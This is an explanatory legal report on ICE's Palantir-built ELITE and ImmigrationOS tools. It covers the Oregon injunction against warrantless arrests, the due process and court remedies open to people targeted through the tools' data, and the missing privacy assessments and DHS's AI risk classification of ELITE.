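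His ruling depended on the second finding an officer must make before a warrantless arrest, that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. He found that ICE officers asked few questions and recorded little about the risk of escape. They copied and pasted standard language or relied on information learned after the arrest, according to Courthouse News' *ICE blocked from warrantless arrests in Oregon*. For one of the two plaintiffs, officers cited "mundane, noncriminal characteristics and activities".

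ICE replied that it had no policy of making such arrests and that these were individual cases. This mattered because the APA allows courts to review an agency's final action, and a few officers' mistakes would not count as one. Kasubhai inferred a settled practice from the number of similar cases in the district. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, he held that this pattern was final agency action even though nobody had produced a written policy.

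According to Dinan (2026) in the Washington Times, the administration also argued more broadly that people in the country illegally are generally flight risks because of their status. But Congress listed escape as a separate requirement from removability, and the administration's reading would make it redundant. Kasubhai held that officers must assess each person individually.

He also found that the abuses "spike" when ICE moves from looking for particular people to wide sweeps that take in "collaterals", the agency's word for removable people officers were not looking for. A map of where possible targets cluster would make such sweeps easier to plan. He faulted the arrests that followed.

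The injunction bars warrantless civil immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape. ICE must also report every 30 days on any warrantless arrests and the specific facts behind them. The order does not restrict ELITE, Mobile Fortify, licence plate checks or any source of data.

An officer could therefore use ELITE every day and still comply with the injunction. If the map led him to a man with a final removal order, he could get an administrative warrant and make the arrest. If he made the arrest without a warrant and without considering whether the man was likely to escape, he would violate the injunction even if everything on the map was accurate.

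### Did the January memo cure the problem?

The government's main answer to the injunction was a memo Todd Lyons had sent to officers on January 28, a week before the hearing. Its lawyers argued that the memo had resolved the issue by telling agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. DHS also told Fox News that its operations comply with the Constitution and "all applicable federal laws".

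The argument has some force, because if ICE had really changed its practice, an injunction would do little more than repeat instructions officers already had. The government also objected that people who feared future arrests faced only a speculative danger, and a court is entitled to consider that.

Kasubhai doubted that the memo described what officers were doing. He applied the rule that a defendant cannot end a case simply by stopping the conduct that led to it, because the defendant could resume it once the case was over. He wrote that ICE had "a longstanding history of noncompliance with these same laws" and that he had "no confidence" it would stop.

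The memo could not have fixed every problem in any case, because it told officers to count simply leaving the scene as escape. Kasubhai's February 4 order follows the statute's wording and does not define "escape". In November, however, he criticised officers for repeating that they were "unaware" of a person's community ties, which suggests that he expects them to ask about the home, work and family connections that the memo played down.

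Events since February have supported the judge's doubts about the memo. ICE had both the memo and a court order for most of 2026, and he found that it still did not comply with them.

### Who the order protects, and the appeals

On June 24, 2026, Kasubhai certified the case as a class action. One group, the Warrantless Arrest Class, consists of people whom ICE has arrested or may arrest in Oregon without a warrant and without the required individual assessment. A subclass covers arrests without an assessment of escape risk. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, he noted that ICE had arrested hundreds of Oregonians and was targeting thousands more.

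Certification matters because the Supreme Court limited universal injunctions in 2025, so a judge can no longer readily protect people who are not part of a case. Without the class, the order might protect only the two named plaintiffs. The wider class could also let the plaintiffs raise the question of how accurate ICE's leads are, since they allege that ICE arrested people without probable cause to believe those people had violated immigration law. The February injunction did not depend on that claim.

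The government appealed the injunction on April 6 and the class certification on July 6. Innovation Law Lab, the Oregon group that brought the case, is working on the appeals with Public Citizen. According to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*, the two groups asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the second appeal because the government had not sought the permission the rules require to appeal certification before the case ends. Even if they succeed, the injunction appeal will remain.

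On August 31 Kasubhai refused to pause the case during the appeals and denied two government motions to dismiss. As of November 5, the docket showed no Ninth Circuit decision in either appeal, so the injunction was still in force.

### How many arrests did ICE leave out?

On September 4 the plaintiffs asked Kasubhai to enforce his order. They said ICE had made hundreds of warrantless arrests since February but had given them documentation of only 24, according to OPB's *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026). The government denied this. Four men ICE arrested in 2026 testified at a hearing later that month.

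An officer identified as J.G. testified that in July he and his partner had sat in a Walmart car park in southern Oregon, looking up the plates of nearby vehicles. When one matched, they quickly obtained an administrative warrant for the driver, followed his car to a lake and arrested him and his passenger. J.G. wrote in the passenger's arrest report that he had known the man's name and immigration status before the stop, but he admitted in court that he had known neither.

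The government's lawyer called this a simple mistake and said she did not think it was malicious. Kasubhai disagreed in his ruling of November 2, writing that J.G. "lied in an official record" to make the arrest look as if it had followed a lawful warrant. OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026) reports that Kasubhai thought the finding cast doubt on every such report by ICE officers in Oregon. The report, Form I-213, is often the government's main evidence in a removal case, so a false one can harm a person long after the arrest.

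The licence plate led officers to the driver, and they had a warrant for him before they stopped the car. They had no information about the passenger and no warrant for him. Innovation Law Lab argued that the passenger's later warrant was invalid because ICE issued it after arresting him. J.G.'s account began with licence plates, so it is better evidence about how ICE documents arrests than about ELITE.

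The counts of warrantless arrests after the injunction differ widely:

| Source | Warrantless arrests in Oregon after the injunction |
|---|---|
| Government's documents, as described in the November ruling | 13 |
| Arrests documented by ICE, according to the plaintiffs in September | 24 |
| Plaintiffs' estimate | Hundreds |
| Judge's finding for February to August 2026 | "Significantly more than 13" |

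It is unclear why the first two figures differ. The larger gap exists mostly because ICE counted an arrest as having a warrant if its officers had produced one, while Kasubhai found many of those warrants invalid. At the September hearing, he had asked both sides for briefs on when an administrative warrant expires, which suggests he was considering problems besides late paperwork.

He did not give a total, so the plaintiffs' estimate remains unproven. "Hundreds" means at least 200, and if the true number were 200, the government's 13 would be about one arrest in fifteen.

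He also found mistakes that should have been easy to catch. One report placed an Oregon arrest in California, and reports of different arrests contained nearly identical language. He now requires the government to give Innovation Law Lab all of its arrest documents, along with body-camera footage of arrests made on or after September 1.

### Evidence that could still emerge about ELITE

The plaintiffs may still learn more about how ICE chose Woodburn. In January Kasubhai ordered the government to produce documents describing the assignment and instructions that led to M-J-M-A-'s arrest. In September he ordered it to hand over unredacted copies of documents it had withheld as sensitive law enforcement material. He also allowed the plaintiffs to question an ICE representative under oath about the agency's operations across Oregon that October and November.

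The September order also mentions "missing data from Agent JB", apparently the officer who gave the most detailed testimony about ELITE. Kasubhai authorised written questions and depositions about what is missing and whether anyone tried to recover it. The docket does not describe the data or explain how it went missing, so it may have nothing to do with ELITE. But if it includes J.B.'s messages or searches from the days around the raid, it could help show whether the map had any part in sending the team to that apartment complex.

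## Can a targeted person learn of the data and contest it?

A targeted person can usually learn of the data and contest it only after an arrest, and then only in part. ICE has no known procedure for telling people that they appear on ELITE's map. The immigration court in a deportation case decides whether the person may stay, not whether the lead was accurate. The Constitution guarantees due process to noncitizens inside the country, but as of early October 2026 no court appeared to have decided how that guarantee applies to ELITE or ImmigrationOS. For someone ICE arrests by mistake, a habeas petition will usually be more useful than a demand to see the data.

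### Due process for people inside the country

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive any "person" of liberty "without due process of law". At a minimum, officials must tell people what they intend to do and give them a fair chance to object. The Supreme Court held in *Yamataya v. Fisher* (1903) that immigration officers may not deport someone who has entered the country without giving them a chance to be heard. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), it wrote that the clause protects people whether they are here lawfully or unlawfully. It repeated in *Trump v. J.G.G.* (2025), a case about Venezuelans facing removal under a wartime law, that the amendment "entitles aliens to due process of law" in removal proceedings.

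How much process they get is a separate question. *Due Process and Aliens* (von Spakovsky, 2025), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that noncitizens lack some of the rights citizens have and that Congress has barred courts from hearing many of their claims. Both points are correct but incomplete. In *DHS v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), for example, the Supreme Court held that a man caught 25 yards inside the border could claim only the procedures Congress had provided. Most people on ELITE's map have a stronger claim because they live in the interior, and many have lived there for years.

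### Applying Mathews v. Eldridge to an ELITE arrest

Courts often decide how much process is due by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much an added safeguard would help;
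- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and collect any back payments.

The test applies only once the government has deprived someone of liberty or property. Marking a person's location on a map probably does not count. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and the Court held that damage to his reputation alone was not a loss of liberty. An arrest is plainly a loss of liberty, but *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) suggests that the Fourth Amendment mostly defines the process due for the arrest itself. A due process claim therefore fits best after the arrest, when ICE keeps holding someone or refuses to correct the record that led officers to him.

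Suppose officers go to an address from ELITE and arrest a man with a green card. His file shows a final removal order because the software merged his records with those of another man who has the same name and date of birth.

His private interest is strong because he has lost his freedom and could lose his home and be separated from his family. The government could cite *Demore v. Kim* (2003), in which the Supreme Court allowed ICE's predecessor to hold certain noncitizens with criminal convictions without bond while their cases went ahead. But the man in that case, unlike this one, had conceded that he was deportable.

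To show the risk of error, the man could point out that ICE has published no error rate for ELITE and that an officer in Oregon said its leads were generally not accurate. In *Gonzalez v. ICE*, ICE had lifted about 6 percent of the detainers based only on database searches because they were mistaken. ELITE's error rate could be higher or lower, but at 6 percent, 10,000 arrests would include about 600 mistakes. A check that caught half of them would spare about 300 people from detention.

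The government would answer that it already has such checks. ICE tells officers in its user guide to confirm removability first, and fingerprints taken at booking would probably expose the merged file. Immigration regulations normally require a second officer to examine anyone arrested without a warrant, and ICE must generally decide within 48 hours whether to keep holding the person. These safeguards help somewhat, but a second officer who opens the same faulty file may repeat the first one's mistake.

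This man needs to see the record that lists him as having a removal order, along with its source and the identifiers that tied it to him. Critics tend to ask for the formula behind the address confidence score, which would do him little good once he is in custody because officers have already found him.

The government has a strong interest in not telling people before an arrest, because many would move. ICE can also reasonably want to keep some sources secret. After the arrest, neither reason carries much weight for a basic status record. Disclosure would also take little work, since ELITE has already assembled the file and labels the source of each address. The *Mathews* test would probably favor prompt disclosure of the key records and an independent check after the arrest. It would not favor advance notice.

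A less generous test may replace *Mathews*. In August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Make the Road New York v. Noem* (2025), Judge Jia Cobb used *Mathews* to block the expansion of fast-track deportations across the country. An appeals panel vacated her order on June 23, 2026. All three judges agreed, in the opinions reproduced in FindLaw's *Make the Road New York v. Mullin*, that the right test came from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950). Under *Mullane*, a court considers whether the notice was reasonably calculated to inform people and let them object, not whether another safeguard would prevent more errors.

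Under that test, the man's best argument about ELITE would be that ICE never told him what he had to rebut. Proof that a cheap check would halve the mistakes would not be enough. Other courts could still apply *Mathews* in a detention case. The ruling concerned removal procedures and binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., and the Supreme Court applied *Mathews* to a returning green-card holder in *Landon v. Plasencia* (1982).

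### Does the immigration hearing cure a bad lead?

ICE's best answer to a due process claim is that a lead is not itself a legal decision. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that DHS maintains ELITE is not a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. If officers use a lead only to find someone, any dispute about that person's right to stay belongs in immigration court.

This is a good answer for many people. In an ordinary removal hearing, the government must first prove that the person is a foreign citizen. The person may hire a lawyer, examine the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and, if he loses, appeal to a federal court. A wrong address would not help the government prove its case. Eldridge lost for a similar reason, because he could still get a proper hearing later.

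But many people on ELITE's map have no such hearing ahead of them. Palantir says the tool's main targets are people with final removal orders, whom ICE can usually deport without going back to a judge. Most have had a chance to object, but their hearings could not have dealt with later mistakes, such as a merged file or a file that omits a court order now blocking removal. Judges can also order removal in a person's absence. If the hearing notice went to an old address, the person can ask to reopen the case, and the law pauses the deportation while the immigration judge considers the request, but the person has to know about the order and file in time.

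Expedited removal, a fast-track form of deportation, also bypasses the immigration judge unless the person claims to fear persecution. An officer decides and a supervisor approves. In January 2025 DHS extended it to people anywhere in the country who entered without permission and cannot show they have been present for two years. People admitted on a visa are exempt, even if they overstayed.

The forms that officers read out include no question about how long the person has been in the country and no explanation that two years' presence would stop the process. DHS did not contest the trial court's finding that it had deported several people who had been in the country for more than two years. The trial court also found that officers did not refer for an asylum interview about 15 percent of the people who expressed fear. According to FindLaw, the majority attributed such failures to individual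 officers, not the written policy, and held that the government need not advise people of their defences. The dissenting judge replied that people have no meaningful chance to answer the crucial question if officers never ask it.

The dissent has the better argument about people whom ICE finds through its databases. A dossier with an address from 2021 would be evidence that the person had been in the country for more than two years. The officer would have that evidence on his phone, but the person, in custody, would have no way to see it. DHS could reduce the risk of wrongly using expedited removal by requiring officers to check ELITE for older records first.

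The expanded policy took effect on July 17, 2026, according to *D.C. Circuit Allows Expansion of Expedited Removal* (2026), a notice from the immigration lawyers' association AILA. Ten days later, the challengers asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Make the Road New York, *Appellee's Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

Other people will get a hearing but must wait for it in detention. Since July 2025 the administration has argued that a 1996 law requires it to hold nearly everyone who entered without permission, without bond. Under this policy it held Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who had entered in 2005 and had a work permit, until a federal judge found him entitled to a bond hearing. Nine federal appeals courts have rejected the policy and two have accepted it, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s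 immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on October 1 to decide the question.

The justices will also consider how long ICE may hold people whose criminal convictions make detention mandatory. Two green-card holders in that case had spent seven and 21 months in custody, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Arguments on ‘Prolonged’ Migrant Detention* (2026). The appeals court had held that due process eventually requires a bond hearing at which the government must justify the detention, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court to hear challenge to indefinite detention of criminal immigrants* (2026). If the government wins both cases, people could be detained for many months before the hearing that is supposed to correct a bad lead.

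A detained citizen may never reach a hearing, because ICE releases him once it accepts his citizenship. ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained* counted 506 citizens held by immigration agents between January 2025 and early October 2026. Agents had questioned the citizenship of more than a hundred of them, and 36 spent at least a day unable to contact a lawyer or their family. Many of the others had allegedly obstructed or assaulted agents, so the total includes more than cases of mistaken identity. DHS says it does not arrest citizens by mistake.

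ProPublica does not link these cases to ELITE, but they show that an immigration hearing is no remedy for a citizen whose detention ends before the hearing. Leonardo Garcia Venegas, one of the 506, has been detained three times. Foy (2026) reports in *Why Have Immigration Agents Detained This American Citizen Three Times?* that agents followed him home on May 2, 2026 because they did not believe his claim to be a citizen or the REAL ID he showed them.

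### What an arrested person can see and challenge in court

In immigration court, the government usually relies on Form I-213, the arrest report, to prove that someone is a foreign citizen. Immigration judges generally presume the form is reliable and accept it without calling the officer who wrote it, so anyone contesting it must produce evidence that it is wrong. The Oregon judge's finding that an officer had lied in an I-213 would be such evidence, at least in cases involving that officer.

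The usual reason for the presumption is that an officer writes down what the person told him, soon after hearing it. A report that copies a birthplace from a database lacks that assurance. In *Pouhova v. Holder* (2013), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to apply the presumption to a form an officer wrote seven years after the events, using a third party's account. A lawyer could make the same argument about an I-213 built from merged records. The argument would help most when the client had stayed silent, because a person who tells an officer where he was born usually supplies the proof himself.

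The form may not mention ELITE. To find out what else the government knows, the person needs his immigration file. *Dent v. Holder* (2010) is the strongest support for his right to see it. Sazar Dent, defending himself against deportation, said he was a US citizen. The government had not given him the citizenship applications in his file, which his adoptive American mother had made for him. The Ninth Circuit held that the law entitled him to the file and that withholding it had denied him due process.

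The statute behind *Dent* covers records about a person's "admission or presence in the United States" unless the government considers them confidential. An ELITE dossier with dated addresses arguably concerns someone's presence. ICE would probably reply that the dossier is a confidential law enforcement record and not part of the immigration file. No reported decision appears to settle this. *Dent* binds immigration judges only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. Elsewhere, people often have to file a Freedom of Information Act request, which can take longer than the deportation case, and the Act allows agencies to withhold investigative techniques. The Privacy Act offers little more, because ICE has exempted its main enforcement files from access.

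### Can a person keep the evidence out?

Criminal courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search or arrest, but immigration courts generally do not. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the drawbacks of excluding such evidence from deportation hearings outweighed the benefits. It also held that a person cannot suppress his own identity, even after an unlawful arrest.

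The Court left room for excluding evidence obtained through "egregious" violations of the Fourth Amendment or other liberties. Several appeals courts have since recognised that exception. In *Gonzalez-Rivera v. INS* (1994), the Ninth Circuit excluded evidence from a stop that Border Patrol agents had made solely because the men in the car looked Hispanic.

The exception will rarely help a person whom ICE was already looking for, because the government can prove its case with records it had before the arrest. It is more useful to a passenger, roommate or neighbour whom officers meet along the way, because ICE may know nothing about him until he answers questions.

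In *Perez Cruz v. Barr* (2019), ICE took a warrant for employment records to a Los Angeles factory and used the visit to detain and question the workers. The Ninth Circuit held that ICE had broken its own regulation, which requires reasonable suspicion about each person, and ordered an end to one worker's deportation case, though ICE could file a new one. If officers questioned a worker only because ELITE showed many pins on his street, he could rely on the same regulation.

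### Habeas petitions, damages and class orders

A habeas petition goes to a federal judge outside the immigration system and can produce a release within days. Under *J.G.G.*, people challenging their removal this way must file in the district where the government is holding them. Filing quickly is important because ICE can move a person to another state within hours, as it did with the first plaintiff in the Oregon case.

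Habeas has been the main check on detention without bond. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy. Both people whose cases reached the Third Circuit (2026) had won in the trial court. But a habeas judge typically considers whether the law allows the detention, not how ICE found the person, so a petition can succeed without revealing anything about ELITE.

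Congress narrowed habeas further for people in fast-track deportation. A judge may ask only whether the person is an alien, whether ICE issued a removal order that relates to him, and whether he is a green-card holder, refugee or asylee. A citizen or a victim of mistaken identity can still win. Someone without status who has lived in the country for five years cannot use habeas to prove how long he has been here, although two years' presence should have kept him out of the fast track.

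A person may be able to win damages afterward. Suing individual federal officers for violating the Constitution has been very hard since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent for using excessive force. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits against the government itself for wrongs such as false arrest. The person must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years, and the government can defend an arrest that rested on a reasonable mistake.

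*Martin v. United States* (2025) is the closest case to a raid caused by a wrong map pin. FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta after relying on a GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but told the lower court to reconsider whether an exception for officials' discretionary choices protected the government. ICE could invoke that exception to defend its choice of Palantir's software or its decision to trust a score of 80. It would have a weaker argument if an officer had ignored a mandatory instruction, such as a rule to check the house number.

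People could avoid some of these obstacles by suing together for an order that changes the practice, but a 1996 provision, 8 U.S.C. 1252(f)(1), limits such orders. It bars every court except the Supreme Court from acting to "enjoin or restrain the operation of" the main detention and removal laws, other than in an individual's case. In *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), the Court relied on it to throw out class-wide orders requiring bond hearings.

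The provision does not cover the statute on arrests without a warrant, which is in a different part of the immigration code, so judges have been able to restrict those arrests in Oregon, Colorado and Washington, D.C. The appeals court in *Make the Road* also held that the provision does not stop a judge from suspending an unlawful policy under the APA. One of the three judges disagreed, arguing that suspending a policy plainly restrains it.

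ICE can get around the first gap by using more warrants. *Ramirez Ovando v. Noem*, an updated case summary by Elsheikh and Chang (2025), describes Colorado plaintiffs' claim that officers have been holding people first and getting an administrative warrant afterwards. An arrest on a warrant falls under one of the laws that section 1252(f)(1) shields. A lawsuit against ELITE would face the same difficulty, so its plaintiffs would do better to challenge the handling of data, which the shielded laws do not govern directly, than to ask a judge to stop the arrests.

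### The no-fly list and the Houston teachers

In two earlier cases, people challenged government decisions without being able to see the basis for them. The first concerned the no-fly list, which bars suspected security threats from boarding aircraft. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents sued after airlines refused to let them board. The government would not confirm that they were on the list or give reasons.

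Judge Anna Brown applied *Mathews* in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) and held that this violated due process. She ordered the government to create a procedure with notice and a chance to reply. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It also agreed to confirm a citizen's or resident's listing on request and to give an unclassified summary of the reasons where it could. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the new procedure for four people still on the list, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and given them no live hearing.

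The second case concerned software that rated teachers in Houston by their students' test results. The school district had set a goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. The software's maker kept its code secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had no meaningful way to guard against an error and let their due process claim go to trial. He did not think the company had to give up its trade secrets, because the district could stop using the scores to fire people. The parties settled on roughly those terms.

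| | No-fly list | Houston teacher scores | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Bars a person from flying | Could cost a teacher the job | Sends officers to an address |
| Interest at stake | Freedom to travel | Property interest in a job | Physical liberty, once officers make an arrest |
| What the person could see | Nothing at first; a summary after the lawsuit | The score, but not a way to verify it | Nothing before an arrest |
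| Result | Old procedure unlawful; new one upheld | Claim allowed to go to trial; settled | No ruling |

As in both cases, ELITE involves secrecy and leaves people unable to correct mistakes. *Kashem*'s lesson that courts will accept a partial explanation when full disclosure could harm security also applies. *Houston*'s remedy would suit ELITE too, because ICE could protect Palantir's code and still bar officers from treating the score as proof of anything but an address.

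It is harder to argue that ELITE harms people directly. The no-fly list itself stopped people from flying, and Houston planned to dismiss teachers because of their scores. With ELITE, an officer makes the arrest, and ICE would say that the decision is his. The comparison becomes much closer if the officer merely follows the map, or if the same faulty record causes repeated arrests. Kimery found that ICE's data can also feed border screening, so a mistake could cause the person trouble every time he travels.

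### No due process ruling on ELITE or ImmigrationOS

As of early October 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on a due process challenge to either tool. The Oregon case came closest. IBTimes UK reported that the judge found a Fifth Amendment violation there, but his injunction did not restrict the software. *DHS Sued Over ICE Citizenship Proof Requirement* (Martínez, 2026) describes a proposed class action from February 2026 that raises due process claims for US citizens over agents' demands for proof of citizenship in the field.

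The lawsuits that directly target Palantir's tools seek records. Besides the suit by Just Futures Law, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) is suing ICE, DHS, the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention over how they use Americans' personal data in systems Palantir built. It sued in April, and the case remains open.

Secrecy helps explain why there is no constitutional case. A plaintiff must show that ELITE harmed him or is about to, and a person who has never seen his dossier can seldom prove that it led officers to him. The plaintiff most likely to succeed is a citizen or green-card holder whom officers have arrested more than once because of the same wrong record, after he asked ICE to correct it. He could show a clear loss of liberty and an error that no immigration hearing had fixed. His situation would resemble that of the travellers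 in *Latif*, who were repeatedly blocked by a list they could not see.

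## What have ICE and its overseers disclosed about these systems?

ICE and DHS have disclosed far more about ICM, the older case system, than about the newer Palantir tools that help deportation officers choose whom to arrest. DHS published a privacy impact assessment for ICM in 2016 but apparently has not published one for ELITE or ImmigrationOS. DHS lists ELITE in its public inventory of AI uses and briefly explains there why the tool does not need the safeguards that apply to high-impact AI. That explanation is reasonable for the AI inside ELITE but does not cover everything officers do with its map. Audits and letters from Congress have added little, and the most revealing recent documents came from a lawsuit about elections.

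### What ICE must publish

A system of records notice describes a group of files, while a privacy impact assessment describes the technology that handles them. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete an assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles information identifying people. The agency must explain what information it will collect and why, who will receive it, and how the agency will protect it. It must publish the assessment "if practicable", though it may withhold material for security reasons or to protect sensitive information.

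White House guidance from 2003 calls for a new privacy assessment when an agency merges or matches databases, or starts systematically adding commercial data to an existing system. ELITE puts immigration files, health department addresses and probably purchased data on one map. The guidance, like the Privacy Act, protects only citizens and green-card holders, but that would not exempt ICE, because some of the people it may lawfully deport hold green cards.

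| System | Privacy impact assessment | System of records notice | DHS's 2025 AI inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | June 2016 | 2025 notice on search, arrest and seizure records | Not listed by name |
| ImmigrationOS | None known | None known by name; the ICM notice may cover it | Not listed by name |
| ELITE | None published | None known by name; a 2021 notice on analysis tools may cover it | Listed in January 2026 |

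The lack of a notice naming ELITE is not necessarily a violation, because an agency can put new software under an existing notice if the records and their uses stay within its terms. An old assessment is harder to apply to new software. DHS (2016) disclosed in its ICM assessment that the deportation branch would query ICM for its civil cases and that ICE's internal investigators could audit the system for misuse. ICE could argue that the assessment covers ImmigrationOS, which extends ICM. But ICE bought ImmigrationOS to select people for arrest and track who leaves the country, which are much broader uses than looking up a case.

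ICE could also cite assessments of the databases that supply ELITE. Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026) reports that DHS published one for the Enforcement Integrated Database in 2019. That assessment cannot show what happens when ELITE combines arrest records with addresses from a health agency. Under the 2003 guidance, combining data this way is a reason for a new assessment.

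### New recruits and the missing assessment

Loftus reported in The Intercept on September 3, 2026 that the government had never published an assessment of ELITE, and that new officers were using the app before their background checks cleared. His unnamed sources included five ICE officials, each from a different region, and a deportation officer who joined during the hiring surge. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS official, spoke on the record. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to him.

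The officer said ELITE was one of the first applications new recruits received and that they could open it "without full background clearance". The five officials said that officers with unfinished checks were still working in all their regions, some nearly a year after ICE had hired them. Reuters had reported in February that thousands of recruits were working without cleared checks. These accounts make it likely that access by unvetted officers was widespread, although nobody has published a count of those who used the app. Callahan warned that such officers could misuse the data.

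Callahan also said that ELITE had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. She ran the DHS privacy office from 2009 to 2012, so she knows how the process should work, but she was not there when ICE brought in ELITE. ICE may have written an assessment and not published it.

Her figures on the office's output make that less likely. She told The Intercept that the privacy office had published one assessment in the past year, compared with 228 (about 65 a year) during her three and a half years in charge, according to Direct Message News. DHS has not stopped producing assessments altogether. In August 2026 it apparently completed one for Helix, a Secret Service platform that combines video, face recognition and licence plate data from protected sites (Bennet, 2026, *DHS Clears Secret Service Use of Helix Platform*).

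An assessment would have made ICE state who could open ELITE and on what conditions, though it would not have stopped the agency from giving recruits the app. Outsiders could then have compared ICE's statement with what the officers described.

### Why courts rarely hear complaints about a missing assessment

The E-Government Act does not give anyone a right to sue over a missing assessment, so plaintiffs usually rely on the APA. They must also have standing, meaning that the agency's failure concretely injured them, and most cases have failed on this requirement.

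In 2017 EPIC, a privacy group, sued a presidential commission that was collecting state voter records without a privacy impact assessment. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress had required assessments to protect individuals' privacy, not to give organisations information, and EPIC had no personal data of its own at risk. EPIC then sued on behalf of its members over the plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. In *EPIC v. Department of Commerce* (2019), the same court held that the members had not shown that the missing assessment would expose their answers.

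EPIC's argument had some support in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), in which the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said election law required a lobbying group to disclose. The E-Government Act also requires publication, but after the D.C. Circuit's rulings almost nobody can enforce that requirement in Washington, where many suits against federal agencies begin.

Someone arrested because of a bad record in ELITE would have a better claim to standing, but would have to connect the arrest to the missing assessment and could seldom see the record. Winning might bring only an order to write the assessment, and ICE could keep using the map in the meantime.

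A lawsuit can still prompt an agency to publish an assessment. In January 2025 federal employees sued the Office of Personnel Management over a new government-wide email system that had no published assessment. The office released one about a week later, and the judge then declined to block the system.

### Which AI counts as "high-impact"?

The White House budget office (OMB) set separate rules for AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying criminal suspects, producing risk assessments of individuals, and monitoring or tracking where people are.

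An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

- test it before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an AI impact assessment, covering the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights, and have an independent reviewer inside the agency check it;
- monitor it for errors and harm;
- train the staff who use it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
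- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI. An official who decides that a presumed high-impact use is not in fact high-impact must record the decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons.

DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* labels ELITE "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" and confirms that the tool handles personal information. DHS gave three reasons for the determination: ELITE outputs only standardized addresses, officers check that output, and enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation.

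DHS removed 46 active uses, including ELITE, from the high-impact category this way and classed 51 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported a human decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that "principal basis" was "a pretty high definitional bar".

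### Does DHS's reason fit the way officers use ELITE?

OMB wrote that an AI use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so DHS cannot rule out that label by pointing to human review alone. It has to show that the output is not a principal basis for what officers do, and human review helps show this only if it could change the result.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the department's reliance on human review a fallacy. She works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, but wrote in a personal capacity. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objected when DHS used the same reasoning under the Biden-era rules, noting that people tend to defer to automated results. ICE's handling of its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, lends some weight to that worry. ICE has called a match in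 the app a "definitive" determination of a person's status, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, though in the Woodburn raid the app returned two different people for the same woman.

DHS has a better argument based on OMB's definition of AI, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. That exclusion appears to cover ELITE's map and filters. It also covers the address confidence score if the score comes from a fixed table of weights. Only the language model that reads addresses from rap sheets and warrants would then count as AI. OMB accepts that AI can play a part in a high-impact activity without being high-impact itself.

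A single address can decide which house officers visit. If ICE has two matching addresses for a man from benefits agencies, a third matching address that the model extracted from a warrant makes little difference. If the warrant is the only source, the model's reading is the main reason an arrest team goes to that house. An officer would catch a misreading by opening the original warrant, but not by looking only at the dossier. DHS has not published how many leads depend on an extracted address alone.

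Testimony about the score is more damaging to DHS's account. The Oregon officer J.B. said officers would not go to a house with one pin and a likelihood of "like 10 percent" that the person lived there, according to 404 Media. So ELITE's score can determine where officers go. If machine learning produces the score, DHS's claim that ELITE is not a principal basis for action is hard to defend. If a fixed formula produces it, OMB's AI rules may not apply to the score, even if officers rely on it heavily.

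DHS's classification is therefore defensible for the language model, but it is almost no guide to the risks of the tool as a whole. Those risks come mostly from joining records and mapping people, the kinds of practices a privacy impact assessment covers.

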